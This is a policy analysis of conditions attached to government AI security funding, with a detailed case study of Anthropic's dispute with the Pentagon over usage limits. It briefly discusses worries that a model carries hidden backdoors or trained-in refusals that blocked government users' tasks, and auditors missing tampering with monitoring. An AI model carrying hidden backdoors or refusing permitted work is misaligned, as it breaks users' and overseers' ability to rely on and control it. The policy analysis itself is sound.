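The second model is closest to a funding condition, because a developer accepts it to win federal business and can avoid it by selling elsewhere. The requirements would have three tiers, based on how sensitive the government's use is, and a company that broke them could lose its authorisation. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements "could deter developer engagement", so the designers of a voluntary scheme may have to settle for weaker security to get companies to join.

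That is a judgement from case studies and interviews, not a measurement of how many developers would leave. It fits the evidence from defence suppliers, where some firms with many commercial customers refused an outside assessment. But it does not show how strict the terms could become before the first developer left, which an official drafting them would most want to know.

The summary of the models also leaves largely open how the security would be paid for. Under the fourth model, the government would share intelligence and expertise, and under the second, it would reward compliant companies with federal sales. No sum is stated under either model for new servers, guards or software. A company could pass some of the cost on in its federal prices, but the report's summary gives no estimate of how much.

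### Joint investment and a sprint to SL5

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) comes closer to proposing public money. For the paper, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security, and public-private partnerships ranked sixth in importance. In these partnerships, the government and the developers would invest together in protection that no single organisation could achieve alone. The argument is that some measures are worth more to the country than to the company that pays for them.

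The two sides would therefore share the cost, but the report's summary does not say how they would divide it or what a developer would have to do in return. Assessment and auditing protocols came seventh in the same ranking, so a partnership might well come with audits, but the summary does not make audits a condition of partnership.

The report discloses that three of its authors, Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, have a commercial interest in these ideas. They work for Irregular, which sells attack testing, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments, and Lahav and Omer Nevo co-founded the company and own shares in it. The disclosure lists partnerships and auditing protocols among the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop that produced the rankings. RAND told the independent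 reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias. This is a safeguard, but an audit requirement still needs support from people who do not sell audits.

The reports supporting these plans are also not fully independent of one another, because Sella Nevo is a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, wrote the SL5 sprint and advised on the governance report.

Nevo's plan goes furthest in what it offers. Over two or three years, the government would pay for or build much of what a developer needs to withstand the most capable states:

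- The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that important programs behave as intended.
- Agencies would fund tamper-resistant hardware and release some protective technology that the government has so far kept to itself.
- Intelligence agencies would share warnings and speed up security clearances for key staff.
- The Defense or Energy Department would lead the construction of highly secure data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

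The government would own the data centres, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories. Only vetted people needed to operate a site could enter it. Smaller pilot sites would come first. They would run finished models but not train new ones, and in an emergency they could house models found after training to be critical.

Nevo gives two reasons why developers will not reach SL5 on their own. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and a company that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that do not. When he wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to concrete measures for comparable models. If developers are still that far below SL5, requiring it without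 paying for most of it would ask them to spend far more than almost any grant is worth.

The least settled part is what developers would owe in return. Nevo wants the tools to exist so that the country has the option of using them, but leaves open whether adoption would be "required, incentivized, or undertaken voluntarily". Before moving a model into a government building, a developer would want to know which of these applied, who could order the move, who would control the computers once the weights were inside, and whether it could take the weights out again.

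### Land instead of money

On one occasion, the federal government offered companies building sites in exchange for accepting security terms. On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, "Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". The order required the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three sites on federal land that companies could lease for large AI data centres. The companies would also get help with permits and grid connections.

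The developers would have paid the full cost of building and running the data centres and arranged enough clean power to match their use. They would also have had to follow security standards covering the site's equipment, data and model weights, and to cooperate with the AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) on evaluating the national security implications of models developed there. The order did not set a RAND security level and left much of the detail to the leases.

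Trump revoked the order in July 2025. No developer appears to have signed a lease under its terms, so there is no evidence of how many would have accepted them.

Federal land would have been an unusually strong basis for conditions. A developer that had spent several billion dollars on a data centre on government land could not have left as easily as a bank could repay the Treasury. A cautious company would therefore have wanted the lease to rule out new security terms later, or at least to specify who would pay for them.

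### What developers have asked for

Developers have mainly asked for things other than security grants. In its March 2025 recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan, Anthropic asked for classified channels with the intelligence agencies and faster security clearances for people in the industry. In its submission the same month, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would bring relief from state AI laws. OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

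These requests make sense for companies that can raise a lot of private capital, since only a government can share classified intelligence, grant a clearance or override state laws. A larger testing office also suits a developer that already cooperates with it, because slow tests could delay its releases. If developers value this support more than cash, a government could attach conditions to it without giving a grant.

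### Leaks, capture and political use

Giving officials access to models creates another way for secrets to leak. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems that collect sensitive details about models could attract attackers. It also said companies might face probing questions about how they designed and trained their models, and about the results of their own attack tests. The danger is greatest for versions with safeguards removed, because a thief would not have to work around refusals. Testing through a connection to the developer's computers would be safer than handing over a copy, but it would give officials less freedom to experiment.

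A developer that suffered a leak could not claim compensation under the June order. Like most executive orders, it states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. The developer would have to rely on a signed agreement that provides its own remedies, or on another law.

Critics have also begun to doubt the testing office's independence. CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and has stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters'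 *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

Some critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute the findings to please the technology industry. This is the risk of capture, in which a body meant to check an industry ends up serving it. CAISSI is especially exposed because it depends on developers to lend it their models voluntarily. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the office more money and attention. Both could happen, and outsiders have little way to tell without published results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that the public should not have to accept what AI produces solely on trust in institutions.

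Developers worry that officials could use what they learn for other purposes. The Super Intelligence Force's leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court, and a Pentagon under secretary whose department buys AI. An incident report written to help the government contain a problem could therefore reach people who decide whether to investigate the company or give it a contract. That gives a developer a reason to report as little as the terms allow. An agreement could reduce this risk by limiting who sees the reports and what they may use them for, as the House's draft on AI incident reporting would partly do. The public accounts of the September accord and the October statement do not mention such a limit.

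## Anthropic and the Pentagon: an AI developer refuses the government's terms

In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lost a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million after it refused a new condition. The contract paid for AI services, not security hardening, but this is the clearest public case of a frontier AI developer turning down government money over its terms. The government then imposed penalties that went far beyond the lost contract, and two courts have since disagreed about whether the penalties were lawful.

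### Two limits on military use

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement to build AI into the department's work. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in one of the two court cases, describes what followed in detail, and most of its account is undisputed.

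Anthropic's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. The version for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and fire on a target without a human decision.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put a similar term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

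Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, an agency might use a model to combine records it may lawfully hold into a file on everyone in a city.

The Pentagon held that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Its negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, also objected to the delay such limits could cause. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander who had to call a supplier for an exception during an attack would have good reason to want a different supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon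 switch suppliers.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the government's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

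The penalties began the next day, just over an hour before the deadline. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. That order would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

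On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 4 March Michael nevertheless emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

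| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Left the designation in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |

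The California court's March order also blocked the president's government-wide ban. In its April ruling, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict, MeriTalk reported.

### Two courts, two answers

In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it publicly. She relied on the timing and on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and the Pentagon, in its four-page risk memo, had held the company's dealings with the press against it. Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, and that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. The government conceded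 that no statute supported Hegseth's order cutting off all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and her ruling did not require it to accept Anthropic's limits. Her decision therefore protects a company from punishment for what it said about a condition. This protection differs from the rule, discussed with the grants to congregations, against using funding to control speech outside a programme.

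But in September, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic under the 2018 act in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. They also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation.

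The majority also decided that a supplier can be a supply chain risk without meaning any harm. It read "manipulate" in the act as skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow something, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. On this reading, a company that enforces limits on its own product could be a supply chain risk.

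Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the act at people who subvert systems by deception. She warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

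The different wording of the two laws explains part of the split, since an American supplier that refuses the government's terms is easier to describe as "any person" than as "an adversary". On speech, the two courts looked at largely the same events but reached different conclusions about why the government had acted, and the difference in wording does not explain that disagreement.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government.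 As of early December, the court appears not to have decided on the request, so the September ruling stands.

### The developer as the security risk

The Pentagon argued that the threat came from the developer, not from intruders. Michael claimed in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

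The evidence before Lin undercut the first claim. Once Claude is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government stopped defending the claim about mid-operation interference.

The Pentagon's other concern, that Anthropic could build unwanted behaviour into a model before delivering it, is harder to dismiss. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that Anthropic admits it trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. Lin looked at one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.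 Even so, testing might miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. At the May hearing, Katsas said the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

But that worry applies to every frontier developer. In Lin's court, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. That left the question of whether Anthropic could be trusted, and the government's lawyer told the appeals court that the company might well announce new red lines. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces real uncertainty if the supplier of a critical tool reserves control over lawful uses of it.

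A customer that distrusts its supplier can usually stop buying, but the Pentagon replied that this would not be enough, because another contractor could build Claude into something it sold to the military. That is a good reason to keep Claude out of sensitive defence systems, but it does not justify cutting Anthropic off from all military contractors or from civilian agencies. Lin also noted that this possibility was not in the risk memo and that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

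Better security would do little to settle this kind of dispute. A developer could reach SL5 and still decide for itself what its next model will refuse to do. If officials regard that control as a risk, they may set conditions on how the developer trains and changes its models, which would be much more intrusive than an audit of its network.

### Less than 1 percent of revenue, or billions

Anthropic could afford to refuse because the contract was small relative to its revenue. Spread evenly over two years, the contract was worth at most $100 million a year. In February 2026, when it announced a $30 billion funding round, Anthropic put its revenue at a yearly rate of $14 billion, so the contract was worth at most about 0.7 percent of that.

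Anthropic told the California court that the government's penalties, taken together, could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the loss would be at least 20 times the most the contract could pay in a year, and at least about 14 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February.

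Anthropic made that estimate for a lawsuit in which it had an interest in showing serious harm. It also assumed that all the measures would take effect, but the March injunction soon blocked many of them. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government pointed to news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave these reports little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. Nobody appears to have published a figure for what Anthropic actually lost.

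The September ruling may have added to the cost. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping entirely goes further than keeping Claude out of defence work, but a contractor may find one company-wide rule easier to enforce than a separate rule for each project. Anthropic could then lose commercial sales that the designation does not forbid.

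Anthropic and the government never broke off relations completely. In April, Anthropic and the White House discussed working together on Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Anthropic also kept its model-testing agreement with CAISI.

### Other developers took the work

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Michael told reporters that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. He said military users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), though he had reasons to present the switch as a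 success. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on one model.

Anthropic's refusal therefore did not make the Pentagon drop the condition. Replacing Claude took months, which suggests the company had some bargaining power at first, but it lost most of it once rivals were ready to do the same work.

Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised these concerns. His January order covered all AI contracts, so OpenAI and xAI presumably accepted some form of the lawful-use term. OpenAI may have obtained protections in another form, since its deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, so a company's acceptance of the terms does not show that all its employees agreed with them.

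The penalties also make later acceptances weaker evidence that developers like the terms, since a company may sign, as Intel did, knowing that refusing could hurt it more than the deal would.

### Audits and incident reports

The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use Claude, so it offers little direct evidence on whether a developer would refuse an audit or a duty to report incidents. Anthropic had already accepted 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, met federal cloud security standards, and supplied models that the Pentagon tested before deployment. The terms it refused in 2026 included none of these requirements.

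Given that record, Anthropic probably does not object to government checks in general, but the record does not show what more intrusive checks it would accept. Vetting a facility is less intrusive than copying a server that holds model weights, and Anthropic needed the vetting to sell to the military. Another developer might allow any lawful use of its model but refuse to give investigators access to the weights.

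A developer that refuses an audit could also have different reasons from Anthropic's. Anthropic said that dropping the two limits would contradict its founding purpose, so a larger contract would probably not have changed its answer. The main burdens of an audit are staff time, expense and some loss of confidentiality. A government can pay for the time and expense and write rules to protect confidentiality.

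It is also unclear whether a developer that refused an audit would face the same penalties. The 2018 act concerns interference with a product or the information on it, and refusing an inspection does not obviously fit that, even on the majority's broad reading. But Anthropic's limits had been in its Pentagon terms for about two years before officials called them a security risk, so a cautious developer would want the agreement to state what happens if it refuses an audit.

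## What the cases share, where they differ, and when an AI developer would decline

The table compares the main cases. Two of them, the bank rescue and Anthropic's Pentagon contract, did not fund hardening, but they provide clearer records of refusals than the security programmes do.

| Case | What the government paid | What it asked for | How closely the terms served security | Main sanction | Who refused |
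|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit security grants, 2025 | Up to $200,000 per site | Certifications on immigration, diversity and boycotts | Hardly at all | Repayment of the whole grant | Some congregations; no count exists |
| Huawei and ZTE replacement | Up to $4.98 billion in all | Removal, proof of disposal, inspections | Directly | Repayment of everything received | At most 4 of 126 approved applications before a first claim |
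| CHIPS Act awards | $39 billion in all | Limits on growth and research in China | Partly: they protect supply and know-how, not the plants | Repayment of the full award | Nobody publicly, over these limits |
| Bank rescue | $204.9 billion | Limits on executive pay and dividends | Not at all | Recovery of bonuses, directors appointed by Treasury | 35 of 263 approved listed banks in one study |
| Defence contracts | The contract price | Security controls, incident reports, forensic access, outside assessment (now suspended) | Directly | False-claims cases, loss of contracts | Some suppliers; no count exists |
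| Anthropic's Pentagon contract | Up to $200 million | Permission for any lawful military use | Not about hardening | Cancellation and exclusion from defence work | Anthropic |

Congregations and Anthropic, which explained their refusals most fully, objected to terms that had little to do with security. But some defence suppliers also refused a term that did serve security, an assessment of their own defences. They complained mainly about the burden, which a higher contract price might have covered, though it would not have resolved an objection of conscience.

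The severity of the sanction explains companies' refusals less than one might expect. The telecom and CHIPS programmes both threatened to take back all the funding, yet there is no clear case of a company refusing because of that threat. Many carriers had to replace the equipment anyway to keep their subsidies, and chipmakers already faced export controls.

### Five ways to respond to a condition

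An organisation that dislikes a condition has more options than signing or refusing. The cases include five responses:

- Refuse, as Anthropic did.
- Apply and decide later, as Jewish organisations advised congregations to do in 2025.
- Renegotiate, as chipmakers did over the draft guardrails.
- Leave early, as 52 listed banks did in 2009.
- Accept the money and under-comply, as MORSECORP did while reporting an inflated security score.

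An AI developer would probably try to renegotiate first. There are few frontier developers, their leaders can reach senior officials directly, and the industry reportedly got the June 2026 order on model testing loosened before anyone had to sign up. A government that counted only refusals would miss most of this bargaining.

Under-compliance is the worst outcome for the government, because it pays for protection it does not get and may still rely on it. Stricter terms can make under-compliance more likely if the money is attractive and the checks are weak, because a company that would have declined if it had to comply may instead sign and hope not to be caught.

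### When a developer should accept

A company that cares only about its finances should accept an award when:

**money + in-kind support > added cost of compliance + expected repayment + expected loss from disclosure + cost of delay or lost freedom**

Expected repayment is the amount the government could take back multiplied by the chance that it does. Expected loss from disclosure is likewise the damage from a leak multiplied by the chance of one. It covers only leaks made possible by giving outsiders access or information, and excludes the risk of theft the company faces anyway. Lost freedom includes sales the company can't make in a forbidden market and releases it has to postpone.

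In an invented example, a developer is offered $200 million for hardening. Compliance would cost it $30 million, and it sees a 5 percent chance of having to repay the whole award. Government access adds a 1 percent chance of a leak that would cost $5 billion. Officials may also test each new model for as long as they like, and the developer expects this to delay a release and cost it $200 million. The second column shows the same award with a fixed testing window that fits the developer's schedule.

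| | Open-ended testing | Fixed testing window |
|---|---|---|
| Award | +$200 million | +$200 million |
| Added cost of compliance | −$30 million | −$30 million |
| Expected repayment | −$10 million | −$10 million |
| Expected loss from a leak | −$50 million | −$50 million |
| Release delay | −$200 million | $0 |
| Net result | −$90 million | +$110 million |

The developer would decline the award with open-ended testing and accept it with the fixed window. For the developer to accept open-ended testing, the government would have to raise the award to about $295 million, which is much more expensive than changing one clause.

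The leak figures are the weakest part of any such calculation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so a developer has no record of past losses to consult. With the fixed window, this developer would break even if the added chance of a leak were 3.2 percent instead of 1 percent, and two careful companies' estimates could easily differ by that much.

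The example also counts each dollar of the award at full value, which is right only if the developer would have bought the same protection with its own money. Ordinary grant rules let a recipient cover allowable costs but not keep a profit. If the developer would not otherwise have hired the guards or bought the servers, it may value $200 million of protection at only $100 million. Its gain under the fixed window would then fall from $110 million to $10 million.

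Refusing can also harm a company. Intel's directors feared what the government would do if they refused, and Anthropic faced penalties far larger than its contract. A developer that expected to lose $100 million by refusing would accept even the version with open-ended testing, on which it would lose $90 million.

The rule also does not cover objections of principle, or executives who put their own interests ahead of the company's. The evidence that pay limits drove banks away is mixed, but requiring a developer's leaders to undergo personal vetting could raise a similar problem.

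### Ranking access, audits and incident reports

The ranking below is a judgement, and it assumes a large US developer that already lets the government test its models and has promised to hire an auditor. Nobody appears to have measured what these conditions would cost such a company.

| Condition | Likely added cost | Likely security value |
|---|---|---|
| Government access | Highest, because of possible leaks and delays | Highest when officials attack the company's network; low when they only test a model |
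| Third-party assessment | Middle; fees are small, but assessors need confidential records | Middle, rising with the depth of the assessment |
| Incident reports | Lowest, if the agreement lists a few serious incidents | Lowest for the company reporting, though a report can warn others |

Access can mean very different activities. A developer might accept model testing in a fixed window and network attacks under strict rules, but refuse to hand over a copy of a server that holds its weights.

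Outside assessments vary in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for checks on developers' safety and security. The costs below are the paper's loose estimates and are very uncertain.

| Level | How auditors work | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rely largely on what the company tells them | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
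| 2 | Gather direct evidence over several months | Long-running concealment, or problems outside their sample | About $1 million or more |
| 3 | Have full access and monitor continuously for years | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Can detect even small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

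The second level looks like the best value among the three AI conditions. It should catch basic security failures and a large gap between reported and actual controls, like the one at MORSECORP. Even if the company's own staff time cost several times the fee, the total would be small for a large developer. The third level appears very difficult today and the fourth infeasible, so a developer could not buy either to satisfy an award that required it.

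Public money could help with independence at the third level, because *Frontier AI Auditing* rules out payment of auditors by the company they audit. A government could pay them directly and keep that money separate from the developer's award. The auditors might still favour the government, so the developer would want a say in how to resolve disputes.

Auditors also need a suitable standard to check against. In *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, found gaps in the standards that data centres commonly follow, including inadequate coverage of checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. A company could pass an ordinary data centre audit and still leave a usable copy of its model poorly guarded.

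A duty to report only stolen weights would place little burden on a company that had no theft. Incident reporting ranks higher among the burdensome conditions if it is worded as broadly as the White House's October 2026 demand.

### How large an award would matter?

Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI told investors that it took in $10 billion in the same period, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The table compares three possible awards with those figures.

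| Possible award | Share of Anthropic's quarterly revenue | Share of OpenAI's quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million, the most that Anthropic's Pentagon contract could pay | 1.2% | 2% |
| $7.9 billion, Intel's main CHIPS award | 46% | 79% |
| $20 billion, the low end of "tens of billions" for SL5 facilities | 118% | 200% |

A $200 million award equals about 26 hours of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, but Nolan reports that it also had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit. It could therefore pay for a $200 million security project without help.

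OpenAI remains far from profitable, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). That might make it more interested in a grant, but it has other sources of money. It was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). A leak that cut that valuation by 5 percent would cost its owners $62.5 billion, so even a 1 percent chance of such a leak would mean an expected loss of $625 million, about three times a $200 million award.

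Delays can also cost more than a typical award. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimated that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. If the cost rises in proportion to size and time, a one-gigawatt site would lose over $400 million for each month of delay. A $200 million award would cover about two weeks of that. If security rules delayed construction for longer, a developer would lose money by accepting the award.

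Managers may also worry about how investors see government control over releases. In June, Roytburg (2026) described the government's ability to shut Anthropic down as a problem for its planned share sale, in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*. A clause that let officials block a release indefinitely would add to that worry, whatever the size of the award.

Reaching SL5 would cost so much that public funding would matter even to the largest developers. But under Nevo's plan the government would own the facilities, so the funding would not be a grant towards a company's own data centres.

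### Is in-kind support the stronger inducement?

For the richest developers, in-kind support is probably worth accepting conditions for, because some of it, such as security clearances, has no private substitute. Nevo notes that better screening of AI staff may also require changes to employment law, which only a government can make.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) supports this argument. It describes what a developer would need to withstand an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. Its five-tier vetting scheme is meant to be the strongest that private companies could feasibly run, but the draft leaves open whether the scheme would be enough without government involvement. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but their participation does not commit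 their companies to it.

The same draft shows why money alone would not persuade a developer to adopt SL5. The standard would cut the protected network off from all outside networks. Systems that work directly with the weights would sit in enclaves, each inside a single building, and could run only approved software. Staff would have to move large files between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. A developer that trains this way could therefore have to give up that method as well as pay for new equipment.

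SL5 looks more achievable for running finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could build such facilities now with proven technology. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so they would suit national security work better than a general chatbot service. A developer might accept SL5 for a separate government system but refuse it for its whole business.

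However, the June 2026 presidential memorandum already offers much of this in-kind support without a funding agreement, so a developer has little reason to accept new conditions for that help. The government would have to offer more, such as space in a secure facility, or withdraw help that protects the country as well as the developer.

Smaller developers may still prefer cash. A classified warning about an attack is of little use to a company that cannot afford the staff to act on it. Smaller developers would also find it harder to judge the value of intelligence before signing, because the government cannot show it to them until they have clearances.

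### Who is left in a voluntary scheme

A single set of terms can attract the companies with the least to protect. Suppose two developers receive the offer with the fixed testing window from the earlier example. They differ only in that a leak would cost the smaller one $500 million and the larger one $20 billion. The smaller developer would gain $155 million by signing and the larger one would lose $40 million, so the government would end up protecting the less valuable model.

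Stronger banks were also more likely to decline rescue money, but they needed it less. In AI security, the company most able to refuse public funding may hold the model that would do the most harm if stolen.

A refusal would also be harder for the government to work around than in the earlier cases. When a synagogue declined a grant, another applicant could use the money, and when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, other developers took over the work. But securing OpenAI's weights would not protect Anthropic's. With so few frontier developers, one refusal could leave a large part of the risk unaddressed, which would give the developer more bargaining power than the congregations had.

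The opposite result is also plausible. The leading developers already do, or have promised to do, much of what an award might require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that other developers have made no public security commitments. Those companies would have to change more, and some might decline an award.

The funding terms mostly determine which effect is stronger. Routine audits favour companies that already have security teams, while broad access and open-ended testing are most burdensome for companies with the most valuable models and the tightest release schedules. If the government wants the leading developers to join, it should focus more on the access and testing terms than on the size of the award.

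### Which design choices would help

An AI security award should leave out terms unrelated to security, because a narrow purpose removes the objections that money cannot resolve, such as those of Anthropic and the congregations. The security duties should still apply wherever a company keeps the weights, including in saved checkpoints. If they covered only equipment bought with federal money, an intruder could take the weights from any other server that held them.

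Fixed terms would reassure a developer that had watched the government reopen Intel's award. Fixed security terms are harder to write than fixed financial terms, because a standard that is adequate in 2026 may be useless against attacks in 2028. A reasonable compromise would let the government update the security requirements and let the recipient leave if an update adds too much cost. The recipient would keep payments for work it had finished and return the rest. Banks could leave in a similar way once Congress made repayment easier. A later Congress could still change the terms, as the banks also learned.

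Limits on the use of disclosed information matter most for access and incident reports. An agreement could bar officials who buy AI or investigate companies from seeing the results of an attack test, unless the results show a crime. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that agreements specify permitted uses, and that auditors work on company premises or in secure test environments. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such environment, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. The government should also collect less information, because a confidentiality agreement does not protect it from hackers.

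Staged payment, as in the telecom programme, leaves the government with less to recover if a project fails. Anthropic could easily wait for the money, but a start-up might have to stop work.

The timing of the first payment matters even for a rich company. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that building security into an AI data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, which is sometimes impossible. An award paid only after a final inspection could arrive too late to influence the design. The government could instead pay first for an approved design, then for construction, and hold back the last part until the site passes an attack test.

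Graduated repayment would barely change the developer's calculation. In the invented example, the expected cost of full repayment is only $10 million, so cutting the penalty by four-fifths would lower that cost by $8 million. The better argument for graduated repayment is that the government would be more likely to impose the penalty, given how little the FCC has sought from carriers that broke its rules. Mitch and colleagues found that security regimes in other industries used sanctions sparingly and usually gave companies time to fix a problem first.

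A workable scale of remedies might start with a deadline for repairs, move to a suspended payment, and then require repayment of the cost of the missing protection. The government could keep full repayment for fraud or deliberate concealment, and it should avoid a rule as rigid as the CHIPS Technology Clawback.

### The case for a mandate

These changes would make an award easier to accept, but they might make it less useful. A published security plan, a shallow audit and a short list of reportable incidents would add almost nothing to what the leading developers already do, so the government could get full participation while paying companies for their existing practices.

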